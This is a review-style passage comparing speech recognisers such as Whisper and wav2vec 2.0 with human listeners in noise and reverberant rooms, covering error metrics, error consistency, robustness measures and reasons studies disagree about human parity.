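# Speech recognisers and human listeners under unfamiliar acoustic conditions

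## How listeners and speech recognisers are compared

Speech recognisers are computer systems that convert recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). They are used to write subtitles, take dictation and transcribe meetings. Researchers have compared them with people for decades, and for most of that time people were far more accurate. The gap closed first on clear, carefully read speech. In 2015 Deep Speech 2's developers reported that it got 5.3% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard set of audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8% for human transcribers. By 2022 the best recognisers got 1.4% wrong.

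Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, cite those figures and report that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech equalled or beat a person on LibriSpeech but made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other collections of speech. The recognisers had therefore not learned quite what a human listener knows. Finding where the two differ requires some knowledge of how recognisers work and measures more detailed than a single percentage.

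### From sound to text

A recogniser starts with a waveform, which is a list of air pressure measurements, usually 16,000 for each second of speech. Many designs convert this into a spectrogram, which shows the energy in each frequency band over time. Whisper, built by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, takes 25-millisecond slices of sound, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures 80 frequency bands in each. The spectrogram doesn't mark where one word stops and the next begins, and the pattern for a given word varies with the speaker and the room. The recogniser has to find the words that best account for the whole pattern.

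Older systems split that job into parts. At their core was the hidden Markov model, which treats a spoken word as a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each vowel or consonant. The states are "hidden" because only the sound is observable. Each state has some probability of giving way to the next, which allows for fast and slow talkers, and some probability of producing any particular slice of sound, which a neural network estimates in the later "hybrid" systems. A separate language model, built from text alone, supplies the probability of each sequence of words. If X is the sound and W a candidate sequence of words, the system searches for the W that gives the largest value of

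P(X | W) × P(W)

where the acoustic part supplies P(X | W), the probability of that sound given those words, and the language model supplies P(W). An engineer can switch the language model off and see what the acoustic part delivers without it. Newer designs do not come apart so neatly.

The speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) learns mostly from untranscribed speech. A stack of filters converts the raw waveform into one vector (a list of numbers) every 20 milliseconds. Training then hides about half of these vectors, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds. A Transformer, a type of network in which every moment of the recording can affect the representation of every other, has to identify the true content of each gap among candidates that include 100 wrong ones from the same recording. This is called self-supervised training because the recording itself supplies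 the correct answers. The largest training set held about 53,000 hours of audiobooks.

Engineers then add an output layer and fine-tune the network on transcribed speech to produce characters, using a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each 20-millisecond step, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. A rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "hh-e-ll-l-oo" becomes "hello". With only ten minutes of transcribed speech and an added language model, the largest version got 4.8% of words wrong on LibriSpeech test-clean.

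CTC picks each letter without regard to the letters picked before it, so wav2vec 2.0 can output strings that are not words. It can still use context, because the Transformer has already mixed information from the whole utterance. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how strongly error rates depend on how predictable the text is. They found that a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 made more use of textual context than a hybrid one, despite having no explicit language model.

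Whisper's encoder represents the audio, up to 30 seconds at a time, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, based on the audio and the text already written. The decoder is in effect a language model with access to sound. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that engineers call this "weak" supervision because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are right. During development, Whisper tended to add plausible but wrong names for the people speaking, because many of its training transcripts named the speaker. Further training corrected this, but the error shows how such a decoder can write text with no basis in the sound.

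### Familiar to whom?

Engineers call a recording out of distribution when it is unlike the data a system was trained on. Radford and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing two recognisers that got the same percentage of words wrong on LibriSpeech. The wav2vec 2.0 model had been trained on LibriSpeech, while Whisper had not used the training portion of any of the test collections.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
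|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| TED-LIUM, lectures | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading aloud | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Average over 13 collections other than the first | 29.3 | 12.8 |

The same paper argues that comparisons with people had long favoured recognisers. A volunteer who transcribes audiobooks in a laboratory has had little or no practice on that collection, so the human score measures how well general experience carries over. A recogniser trained on a thousand hours of the same collection has a much easier task.

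"Out of distribution" is harder to define for people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in their vision study, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, that people have no finite, controlled training set from which to measure a departure. They instead define how far out of distribution a distortion is by how much it lowers human accuracy from its level on undistorted images. This puts different distortions on one scale and identifies those so severe that people are only guessing, where there is little left to compare. But the scale measures difficulty only for people, and a distortion that is very hard for listeners may be routine for a recogniser trained on thousands of examples of it.

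For many recognisers, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included the test conditions. OpenAI released Whisper's models and code but not its 680,000 hours of training audio. Radford and colleagues searched the training transcripts for overlap with TED-LIUM, the test collection they thought most at risk, and they warn that some of the commercial systems they compared may have been trained on the public test sets. A high score on noisy or echoing speech could therefore mean that the recogniser copes with new conditions or that it was trained on similar ones. Web audio surely contains plenty of noise and echo, but it contains far less speech that a researcher has chopped up and reassembled, which is one reason such artificial material is useful.

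Training can greatly affect how recognisers compare with listeners. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) recorded one speaker with severe dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. Listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers all got more than 70% of the words wrong on average. After fine-tuning on this speaker's own recordings, the recognisers did better than the listeners, though they still got more than 23% of the words wrong. Because the fine-tuning was specific to one speaker, this is weak evidence that the recognisers became better at recognising speech in general.

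### Equal accuracy

A recogniser can resemble a listener at three levels. It can be equally accurate, it can make the same errors on the same items, and its errors can change in the same way when the context changes. The context is the speech around the test word, which is the word to be identified. Most published comparisons measure only accuracy.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. It adds the substituted, deleted and inserted words (S, D and I) and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

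word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the boat left the harbour at noon" and the transcript reads "the goat left harbour at noon today". "Goat" is a substitution, the missing second "the" is a deletion and "today" is an insertion, so the word error rate is 3/7, or 43%. Insertions add errors without adding to the number of words spoken, so the rate can exceed 100%. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann report a Whisper transcript that repeated itself in a loop and had an error rate above 2,000%.

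Differences in spelling and layout also count as errors unless the text is standardised first. Radford and colleagues found that standardising features such as contractions cut error rates on some collections by up to half. They developed their rules by examining Whisper's output, and they concede that the rules might favour it. The choice of recordings also matters. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) found recognisers about level with Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers, but a check against the full collections showed that this result depended on which recordings were tested.

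Listeners and recognisers that perform equally well in one condition may not do so in another. De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe recordings with and without background noise, allowing them to pause and replay. On clean speech, the listeners scored 95.1% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 96.1%, and the Turbo version of Whisper had a similar score. In noise, the listeners fell to 85.6% and wav2vec 2.0 to 70.2%, while Whisper Turbo scored 94.1%.

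Hearing researchers prefer to vary the noise and find the speech reception threshold, which is the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half the words. A lower threshold is better. The ratio gives the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults* describes QuickSIN, a clinical test that plays six sentences, each with five scored words, against a babble of four voices. The ratio falls by 5 dB with each sentence, from 25 dB to 0 dB. If a listener gets four of the five words at 5 dB (80%) and one at 0 dB (20%), a straight line between those scores crosses 50% at 2.5 dB, which is the listener's threshold. The average for people with normal hearing is 2 dB.

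The threshold puts people and recognisers on one scale, and Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* places modern recognisers in the range from normal to mildly impaired hearing. However, the threshold measures only how many words a listener or recogniser gets right, not which ones.

### The same errors

A recogniser can match human listeners in accuracy and still produce quite different transcripts. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, tested four recognisers on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, most of all in strong noise.

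*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes the errors they found. Listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence and fill the gaps with wrong information. The two systems' errors are roughly what one would expect, since wav2vec 2.0 emits letters and Whisper's decoder writes fluent text.

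In an Arabic experiment, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between Whisper and sighted listeners with normal hearing, but the listeners mostly left words out, while Whisper mostly substituted or inserted them. The error rates in the paper's tables do not agree with each other, so the direction of this difference in error types is more reliable than its size. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared eleven recognisers on identical audio and found that systems with similar error rates also failed in different ways, with some missing a large share of whispered words that others transcribed.

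A confusion matrix makes such differences visible. It is a table of how often each presented sound drew each possible answer. The psychologists George Miller and Patricia Nicely made the method famous with a study of English consonants, which *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results* (2016) cites in its own comparison of recognisers and listeners. Here is an invented example for a listener who hears each of three consonants 100 times:

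| Spoken | Reported "p" | Reported "t" | Reported "k" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| t | 6 | 88 | 6 |
| k | 14 | 6 | 80 |

This listener mixes up "p" and "k". A recogniser could have the same three figures on the diagonal, and so the same accuracy, while labelling most of its missed "p" sounds as "t".

The matrix pools all the recordings of a sound, so it cannot reveal whether two observers stumbled over the same recordings. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this, error consistency, in a comparison of people with image-recognition networks. It needs nothing but a list of which items each observer got right. The difficulty is that two good observers will agree on most items by luck alone, simply because both are usually right. Error consistency removes that luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

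kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take a listener and a recogniser who each get 80% of items correct. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, an expected agreement of 68%. Now suppose that their results on 100 items look like this:

| | Recogniser right | Recogniser wrong |
|---|---|---|
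| Listener right | 72 | 8 |
| Listener wrong | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a listener and a recogniser each get 80 of 100 items right and share 12 of their 20 errors, where chance would give 4. They agree on 84 items, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means identical lists of errors, and a negative value means that each tends to succeed where the other fails. The correction for chance matters because two observers who were each about 91% correct would also agree on 84% of items if their errors were independent, but their kappa would be 0.

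If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, kappa cannot rise above about 0.15, even if the less accurate observer makes every error the other makes. Comparisons are therefore most informative when accuracies are similar and neither observer is near perfect. Kappa also ignores which wrong answers were given. It has to be compared with a human baseline, because people do not agree perfectly with each other. On one set of altered images, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a standard network. Vision models have since scored higher. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which used a different task, pairs of people averaged 0.49 and the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59.

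Speech studies more often report correlations. De Oliveira and colleagues found that accuracy on each recording correlated with human accuracy at 0.85 for Whisper Turbo and 0.73 for wav2vec 2.0. But these figures pool clean, noisy and digitally processed versions of the speech, so part of each correlation arises because poor audio lowers accuracy for both humans and recognisers.

Even a high kappa would not show that human listeners and speech recognisers process speech in the same way. Observers that use the same method will make similar errors, but similar errors can also come from different methods. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs that use different procedures but always return the same list.

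### The same response to context

Suppose a listener identifies a test word correctly 90% of the time after one kind of sentence and 70% after another, while a recogniser scores 80% after both. Both average 80%, but only the listener is responding to the context. Shared errors on ordinary recordings would not show that the two use context alike either, because a slammed door that covers a word will make both miss it whatever came before.

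Human listening experiments, here called perceptual tests, are worth reusing on recognisers because psychologists design them around an effect: a particular change in the sound should shift people's answers in a particular direction, under some conditions and not others. A recogniser that is simply good or poor at the task will be so under all conditions, and would reproduce this pattern only by accident. In a reverberant room, for instance, listeners use the speech just before a word to allow for the room's reflections. A recogniser that merely tolerated reflections would gain nothing from that earlier speech.

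Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) tested several recognisers with a series of standard listening experiments in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*. Some systems behaved like people on some tests, but on others every system differed markedly from people. The newer and more accurate systems tended to behave more like people. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) took a similar approach in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, using classic experiments on distorted speech, and also found that recognisers matched human listeners in some cases and failed to in others.

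In a small experiment reported in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) tested whether wav2vec 2.0 shares a bias found in human listeners. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". When people hear a sound halfway between "l" and "r", they tend to report "r" after a "t" and "l" after an "s". De Heer Kloots and Zuidema synthesised a series of sounds running from a clear "l" (step 0) to a clear "r" (step 10) and attached the same series to different opening consonants. They then measured which letter wav2vec 2.0 favoured at each step. Its preference switched to "r" at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s".

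An accuracy score could not have measured this shift, because a sound in the middle of the series has no correct answer. A copy of the network with random weights showed no such shift, and neither did one trained on non-speech sounds, so the bias must come from learning speech. However, the experiment used only two synthetic voices and a handful of syllables, and at some steps in the series the network's highest-scoring letter was neither "l" nor "r", so the experimenters imposed the choice between them. The match with human listeners also does not prove that the shift has the same cause in both. A missing or reversed shift would have been easier to interpret, since it would have ruled out the human pattern directly.

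De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also used probing classifiers, which are easy to confuse with perceptual tests. A probing classifier is a small program trained on a network's internal activity to find out what information is there. Theirs could tell "l" from "r" in ordinary words with 90 to 99% accuracy using networks trained on audio, and with 62 to 71% accuracy using untrained networks, where guessing would give 50%. Information can be present inside a network without affecting the text that the recogniser produces.

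## Recognition accuracy in noise and in reverberant rooms

Accuracy is the crudest way to compare recognisers with listeners, but it is the measure researchers have used longest. The early gap was very large. In 1997 Kingsbury and Morgan, in *Recognizing Reverberant Speech with RASTA-PLP*, played three people 657 telephone recordings of spoken numbers, such as "nine double oh one eight", processed to sound as if they came from a concrete hallway. The listeners got 6.1% of the words wrong. A recogniser trained on clean speech got 71.5% wrong, and the same design trained on speech with the hallway's echo got 50.3% wrong. A different way of analysing the sound reduced this error rate to 44.4%.

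The listeners and the recogniser both had a list of the possible words, so a limited vocabulary doesn't explain the recogniser's errors. The listeners had the advantages of being experienced at transcribing speech sounds and being able to replay each recording as often as they liked. But they made fewer errors on speech in the hallway than any version of the recogniser made on clean speech. Training on echoing speech also made the recogniser worse at clean speech, which wouldn't happen to a listener. Its error rate on clean speech rose from 17.8% to 73.3% because it had fitted itself to one hallway. Lippmann (1997) gathered similar comparisons from that period and concluded that people often made less than a tenth as many errors as recognisers.

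### Speech in noise

The best recognisers now do about as well as people with normal hearing in background noise alone. Patman and Chodroff tested native British listeners, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on sentences that talkers had recorded with and without a cotton face mask. They added one of two noises at several signal-to-noise ratios: speech-shaped noise, a steady hiss with the same average spectrum as speech, or the noise of a pub. The listeners did better than every system except Whisper large-v3, which made significantly fewer errors than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two did equally well.

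Pub noise rises and falls, and it contains other voices. Listeners can catch words in the quieter moments, which may be why they did about as well as Whisper in pub noise. Whisper may also have more trouble picking one voice out of several. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The recognisers and human listeners reached similar scores after very different amounts of exposure to speech. According to UZH, Chodroff's university, wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 960 hours of speech and Whisper large-v3 on more than 500 years of it. People reach similar accuracy within a few years of childhood.

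Recognisers score slightly lower on tests from hearing clinics. Stanford Medicine's rating of normal to mildly impaired came from QuickSIN, the test with a babble of voices. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) measured speech reception thresholds for several sizes of Whisper, using sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. The largest Whisper scored as mildly hearing impaired on US English sentences with hard-to-predict words when speech and noise did not differ in direction.

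Performance in ordinary noise is a poor guide to performance when the speech signal itself is damaged. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, using the kind of speech that police send by radio. A synthetic voice read random New Jersey licence plates in the NATO alphabet, where "A" is "Alfa" and "B" is "Bravo". The recordings then went through codecs, programs that compress speech into bits and rebuild it at the other end. The researchers used one codec from American public-safety radio and one from mobile telephones, and corrupted the bits in bursts of increasing length.

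Twenty-nine paid online workers heard each of 60 recordings once and typed the plate. Janak and colleagues scored each answer by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn it into the correct plate. When the bits were intact, the large version of Whisper did not differ significantly from the listeners under either codec. When the experimenters corrupted the bits, the listeners were significantly better than Whisper in every comparison, and the gap tended to grow with longer bursts of corruption. Google's speech-to-text service did worse than the listeners throughout.

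The listeners had the important advantage of knowing that they would hear a licence plate. The recognisers transcribed the audio as if it could contain anything, and a separate program then matched each word of the transcript to the nearest word in the NATO alphabet. Knowing which words to expect helps most when the sound is worst, so the listeners' advantage may have grown with the damage to the audio. The experiment is good evidence that a general-purpose recogniser would be a risky replacement for a radio dispatcher, but weaker evidence that the recognisers are worse than people at recognising words in damaged audio.

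### Speech in reverberant rooms

The gap in accuracy between speech recognisers and human listeners is clearest in reverberant rooms. Reverberation is the reflections from a room's surfaces that follow each sound and fill the brief silences in speech. This interference comes from the speech itself, unlike the noise of a fan or a crowd, so the tail of a loud vowel can cover the quieter consonant after it. Acousticians describe a room by its RT60, the time a sound takes to decay by 60 decibels, or to a millionth of its original power. A typical office or classroom has an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. The RT60 of Kingsbury and Morgan's hallway ranged from 1.4 seconds at high frequencies to 3.1 seconds at the lowest.

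Hoffner and colleagues tested Whisper in several rooms, using German sentences and noise from a particular location. The gap between listeners and the recogniser reached at least 5.9 dB, which means Whisper needed the speech to be almost four times as powerful, relative to the noise, to get as many words right as the listeners.

Some of that gap comes from the language. Whisper did 4.9 dB worse in German than in US English, even without reverberation. From this, Hoffner and colleagues estimate that the same model could outperform people with normal hearing in English without reverberation. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their finding of a mild impairment on unpredictable English sentences. The direct measurement deserves more weight, because the estimate assumes that the 4.9 dB penalty applies across tests.

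If subtracting the same 4.9 dB puts Whisper ahead of listeners when there are no echoes, its gap to them on German speech must have been smaller than 4.9 dB in that condition. The gap was at least 5.9 dB in the reverberant rooms, so more than 1 dB of it came from the change in listening conditions rather than from the language.

Studies of recognisers alone can vary the room more finely, because they don't need to recruit anybody. The usual method starts with a room impulse response, a recording of how a room reflects a click. If x is the clean speech and h is the impulse response, both as lists of air pressure values, the reverberant speech y is

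y[n] = Σ x[k] × h[n − k]

with the sum running over every k. Each value in the speech sets off its own copy of the room's response, scaled up or down to match, and y is the total of all those overlapping copies. The operation is called convolution. It lets an experimenter put the same sentence into thousands of rooms.

Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, added reverberation from about 5,000 simulated rooms to LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. On 1,500 recordings, the small version of Whisper got 5.2% of the words wrong when the speech was clean and 7.7% when it was reverberant. Its error rate rose steadily with reverberation time (RT60), from about 6% at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

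RT60 doesn't settle the matter, since a microphone close to the speaker picks up little of even a very echoing room. The direct-to-reverberant ratio captures this by comparing the energy that arrives straight from the speaker with the energy that arrives by reflection:

direct-to-reverberant ratio = 10 × log₁₀(direct energy / reflected energy)

When the ratio of direct to reflected sound energy was above 10 dB, Whisper's error rate was close to its rate on clean speech. It got more than half the words wrong in each of the 25 worst recordings, most of which came from rooms with an RT60 above 0.8 seconds and a ratio below −5 dB. In the hallway Kingsbury and Morgan used, the ratio was −16 dB, so the reflections carried about 40 times as much energy as the direct sound.

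Goswami also added white noise to 500 of the reverberant recordings, with the speech 10 to 15 dB stronger than the noise. This is mild by the standards of a hearing clinic, but the error rate rose from 8% to 31%. Goswami attributes the increase to the noise, but the experiment had no condition with noise and no reverberation, so the combination may be responsible. Whisper Turbo performed well on de Oliveira and colleagues' recordings from a soundproofed studio, even though the added noise was stronger, with signal-to-noise ratios of −2.5 to 10 dB. Because Whisper Turbo is larger than the model Goswami tested and the type of noise was different, this is only weak evidence that the combination matters.

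A second paper, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), compares five sizes of Whisper, but its word error rates are unreliable. An earlier version reported that reverberation raised the error rate by 0.12 to 1.07 percentage points, depending on the model, while the current version reports 2.31 to 15.50 points. The current version also gives Whisper large-v3 an error rate of 29% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.0% for the same model on that collection.

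The published error rates are probably percentages of recordings with at least one error, which would be far higher than the percentages of words with errors. The test contained 1,600 recordings, and all ten rates are multiples of 1/1,600 to within rounding. If this explanation is right, the differences of 2.31 to 15.50 points are real but mislabelled.

The paper's character error rates, which count wrong letters, look more plausible. Reverberation raised them from 3.7% to 7.5% for the smallest model, from 1.9% to 2.4% for the medium one and from 3.1% to 4.5% for large-v3. The smallest model's rate rose most, but large-v3's rose more than the medium model's, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that every increase in size makes Whisper less sensitive to reverberation.

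Recordings of real meetings give a harsher picture. In a collection called AMI, each participant wore a headset while a single microphone farther away recorded the same conversation. Ngo and colleagues report these percentages of words wrong:

| Whisper model | LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | AMI meetings, headset | AMI meetings, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 5.6 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
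| base.en | 4.2 | 20.5 | 46.7 |
| small.en | 3.1 | 17.5 | 38.0 |
| medium.en | 3.1 | 16.4 | 37.2 |
| large-v3 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 34.2 |

Moving to the distant microphone slightly more than doubled the error rate for models of every size, though larger models made fewer errors with both microphones. The distant microphone also picks up more noise and more of the other speakers, so reverberation accounts for only part of the increase.

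### Effective robustness

A recogniser's score on audiobooks, in the table's first column, is a poor guide to its score on speech from across a meeting room, in the last. Small.en and medium.en tie on audiobooks, and large-v3 is better than either by only about one word in a hundred, yet even large-v3 misses a third of the words from across a meeting room. To find out whether a new recogniser is more reliable on unfamiliar recordings than its audiobook score suggests, engineers can use a measure from image recognition research called effective robustness.

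The calculation starts with a group of recognisers trained in the standard way. An engineer plots each one's error on a familiar test against its average error on unfamiliar recordings and fits a line through the points. For any score on the familiar test, the line gives the expected error elsewhere. For a new recogniser,

effective robustness = expected error on unfamiliar recordings − actual error

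A positive result means that the recogniser does better on unfamiliar recordings than standard recognisers with the same score on familiar ones. The wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper models that tied at 2.7% on LibriSpeech averaged error rates of 29.3% and 12.8% respectively on the other collections. If wav2vec 2.0 lay exactly on the line for standard recognisers, Whisper's effective robustness would be 16.5 percentage points.

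Effective robustness can mislead when used alone. Suppose a change in training makes a recogniser worse on audiobooks but doesn't affect its accuracy on other recordings. The line now predicts a higher error on those other recordings, so the recogniser's effective robustness goes up, although it has not improved at anything. Researchers therefore also report relative robustness, which is the reduction in error on unfamiliar recordings that a change in training brings about.

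Ngo and colleagues used both measures to test OLMoASR, a family of recognisers that copies Whisper's design but has public training data. They fitted the line to the results of 11 recognisers trained on LibriSpeech. The unfamiliar recordings were the two versions of AMI, Common Voice, the CHiME-6 dinner parties and CORAAL, which contains interviews with speakers of African American English. The OLMoASR models made more errors than the LibriSpeech recognisers on LibriSpeech but far fewer on the other five collections, so they scored well on both measures.

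Ngo and colleagues kept Whisper's design and changed the data, so their experiments also suggest where the robustness comes from. The smallest model had an average error rate of 37.2% over 14 collections when trained on unfiltered web transcripts. Deleting transcripts with repeated lines, a common sign of machine-generated text, removed 40% of the data and cut the error rate to 22.7%. Giving a slightly larger model 20 times as much filtered data lowered its error rate by only 2.1 points. That model may have been too small to benefit from more data, but for small recognisers at least, the quality of the transcripts mattered much more than the hours of audio.

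These comparisons don't include human listeners. Effective robustness measures a recogniser against a line that describes other recognisers, so a recogniser can have high effective robustness and still do much worse than a person. Comparing recognisers with people requires testing both on the same recordings, as Radford and colleagues did with one person.

### Recognisers released in 2026

Hardly anyone has compared the newest recognisers with human listeners. Developers and testing groups publish long tables comparing recognisers with each other, but people normally supply the reference transcripts, so they have no score of their own. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), for example, tests recognisers on background noise and music, accents, emotional speech and conversation. Its references went through two stages of human review, which makes the recognisers' scores more reliable but doesn't show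 how well a person would do after hearing each clip once.

The tables show how much the result depends on the recordings. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) collected English speech on many subjects, with natural background noise and some distant microphones. Google's Chirp 3 got 6% of the words wrong in one subject area and 28% in another, and the other commercial systems varied about as widely. The collection leaves out recordings in which noise or overlapping voices made the speech largely unintelligible, which is sensible for a product test but removes the conditions in which a hearing clinic would look for a difference.

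*Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares seven recent systems on a mixture of children's and older adults' speech, and they get between 6% and 10% of the characters wrong. Its noise robustness test pools noisy recordings with quiet speech, so a system that handled noise badly could still get a reasonably good score if it recognised quiet speech well.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* tested recognisers on studio recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Every system got between 0.8 and 2.5% of the words wrong in normal speech. The error rate of one version of Whisper rose from 1.2% on normal speech to 2.1% on whispers, while that of another rose from 1.0% to 42.9%. Nearly all of the second version's errors on whispers were missing words, because a separate program that detects speech had discarded much of the audio before Whisper could process it. A commercial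 service may contain a similar program that outsiders cannot inspect, so when it does badly on faint or unusual speech, the recogniser itself may not be the cause.

### Why studies disagree about human parity

Radford and colleagues based their claim that Whisper comes close to human accuracy on 25 recordings that professional transcribers had also transcribed. Patman and Chodroff found that Whisper large-v3 did better than listeners in most noise, recognisers did slightly worse than listeners in the clinic tests, and Hoffner and colleagues found a gap of several decibels in rooms. These results can all be correct, because each study made its own choices about the language, sentences, scoring and listeners, and some of those choices shift the result by more than the disputed difference between recognisers and listeners.

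The effect of language is the easiest to quantify. English makes up most of Whisper's training audio. The 4.9 dB penalty for German is larger than many of the differences between listeners and recognisers in English, even though German is one of the better-supported languages. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages, the largest Whisper models of 2022 got under 5% of the words wrong in English. Radford and colleagues report 7.3% for Catalan, 13.8% for Danish and 33.0% for Welsh. In Bengali, the errors outnumbered the words. A claim of parity based on English therefore can't be extended to speech recognition in general.

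The effect of sentence predictability is less clear, and it cannot explain the disagreement alone. If a sentence begins "she posted the", a listener who misses the next word can guess "letter", and so can Whisper's decoder. Audiologists choose less predictable sentences so that listeners can't score well by guessing. Recognisers might be expected to do relatively badly on such sentences, since their decoders are trained on so much text, and the mild impairment that Hoffner and colleagues found is consistent with this. But Patman and Chodroff's sentences were also hard to predict, and Whisper large-v3 outperformed the listeners on them. The licence plates offered no help from grammar or meaning, and Whisper matched the listeners on them until the signal was damaged.

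Whisper works from a single channel of sound, while a listener in a real room has two ears. When the noise comes from the left, the right ear gets a better signal-to-noise ratio, and the brain can also compare the timing of sounds between the ears. If the listeners in Hoffner and colleagues' rooms could hear with both ears where the noise came from, part of the 5.9 dB gap reflects information that Whisper never received. That part matters to anyone choosing between a stenographer and a recogniser, but it is little evidence of how well Whisper uses the sound it does get. Having two ears can't fully explain how well people recognise speech in rooms, since Kingsbury and Morgan's listeners did very well with one simulated channel over headphones. Listeners also use the speech they have just heard to allow for the room, as the next two sections discuss.

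When listeners and recognisers have similar error rates, the scoring rules can determine which appears more accurate. Listeners who can't make out a word often leave a blank, which always counts as an error, while a recogniser usually writes down its best guess and is sometimes right. Such scoring rewards guessing, including the fluent but invented text that some recognisers produce. De Oliveira and colleagues even told their listeners to tag incomprehensible speech. Spelling can also affect the scores, because a transcript can have the wrong form of a word without losing any meaning. Popa, in *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, found that recognisers made fewer errors than Dutch listeners on Flemish speech, but both had trouble with pairs such as "het" and "'t", a full and a shortened form of the same word.

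Replaying a recording can matter more than any of these. In *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026), one volunteer transcribed 40 recordings of children after a single hearing, then again with up to three hearings. The error rate fell from 20.4% to 13.7%, though practice explains some of the drop because the volunteer had just heard every recording. Huisman therefore allowed only one hearing in the main experiment, reasoning that people can't replay a conversation. Popa allowed two, and de Oliveira and colleagues set no limit.

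In that main experiment, 20 listeners got 17.6% of the words wrong, Google's recogniser for telephone speech 12.8% and a recogniser trained on Dutch speech 18.5%. None of the differences was statistically significant. This agrees with the rough parity that Huisman and colleagues found in their wider study.

Huisman's finding of no significant difference is much weaker than a finding of equal accuracy. The statistics for the 40 sentences imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from Google's recogniser making about 9 percentage points fewer errors than the listeners to making about 2 points more. A few sentences had a large effect on the result. Listeners got 81% of the words wrong in one of them, and the two hardest came from the same nine-year-old. An experiment of this size can rule out the tenfold gap that Lippmann described, but not a difference that users would notice.

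Finally, the human score that a recogniser has to match can depend on which listeners are tested. In Aldholmi's Arabic experiment, with noise 10 dB stronger than the speech, blind listeners got 85% of the words right, sighted listeners with normal hearing got 60% and hearing-impaired listeners got 25%. A recogniser that scored 70% would do better than the second and third groups but worse than the first. In Huisman's study, where half of the listeners were parents or carers, that experience made no measurable difference. The parents and carers got 18.0% of the words wrong and the others got 17.2% wrong, perhaps because knowing one's own child's speech is little help with a stranger's.

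The most extreme example comes from *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), which studied a Czech speaker whose speech is very hard to understand. Eight strangers transcribed 25 utterances with an average character error rate of 118%, meaning they made more errors than there were characters. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant, at 42%, significantly outperformed a recogniser adapted to the speaker's voice. That assistant was used to listening to the speaker without seeing them and had a good idea of what they were likely to say.

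## How listeners adjust to a reverberant room

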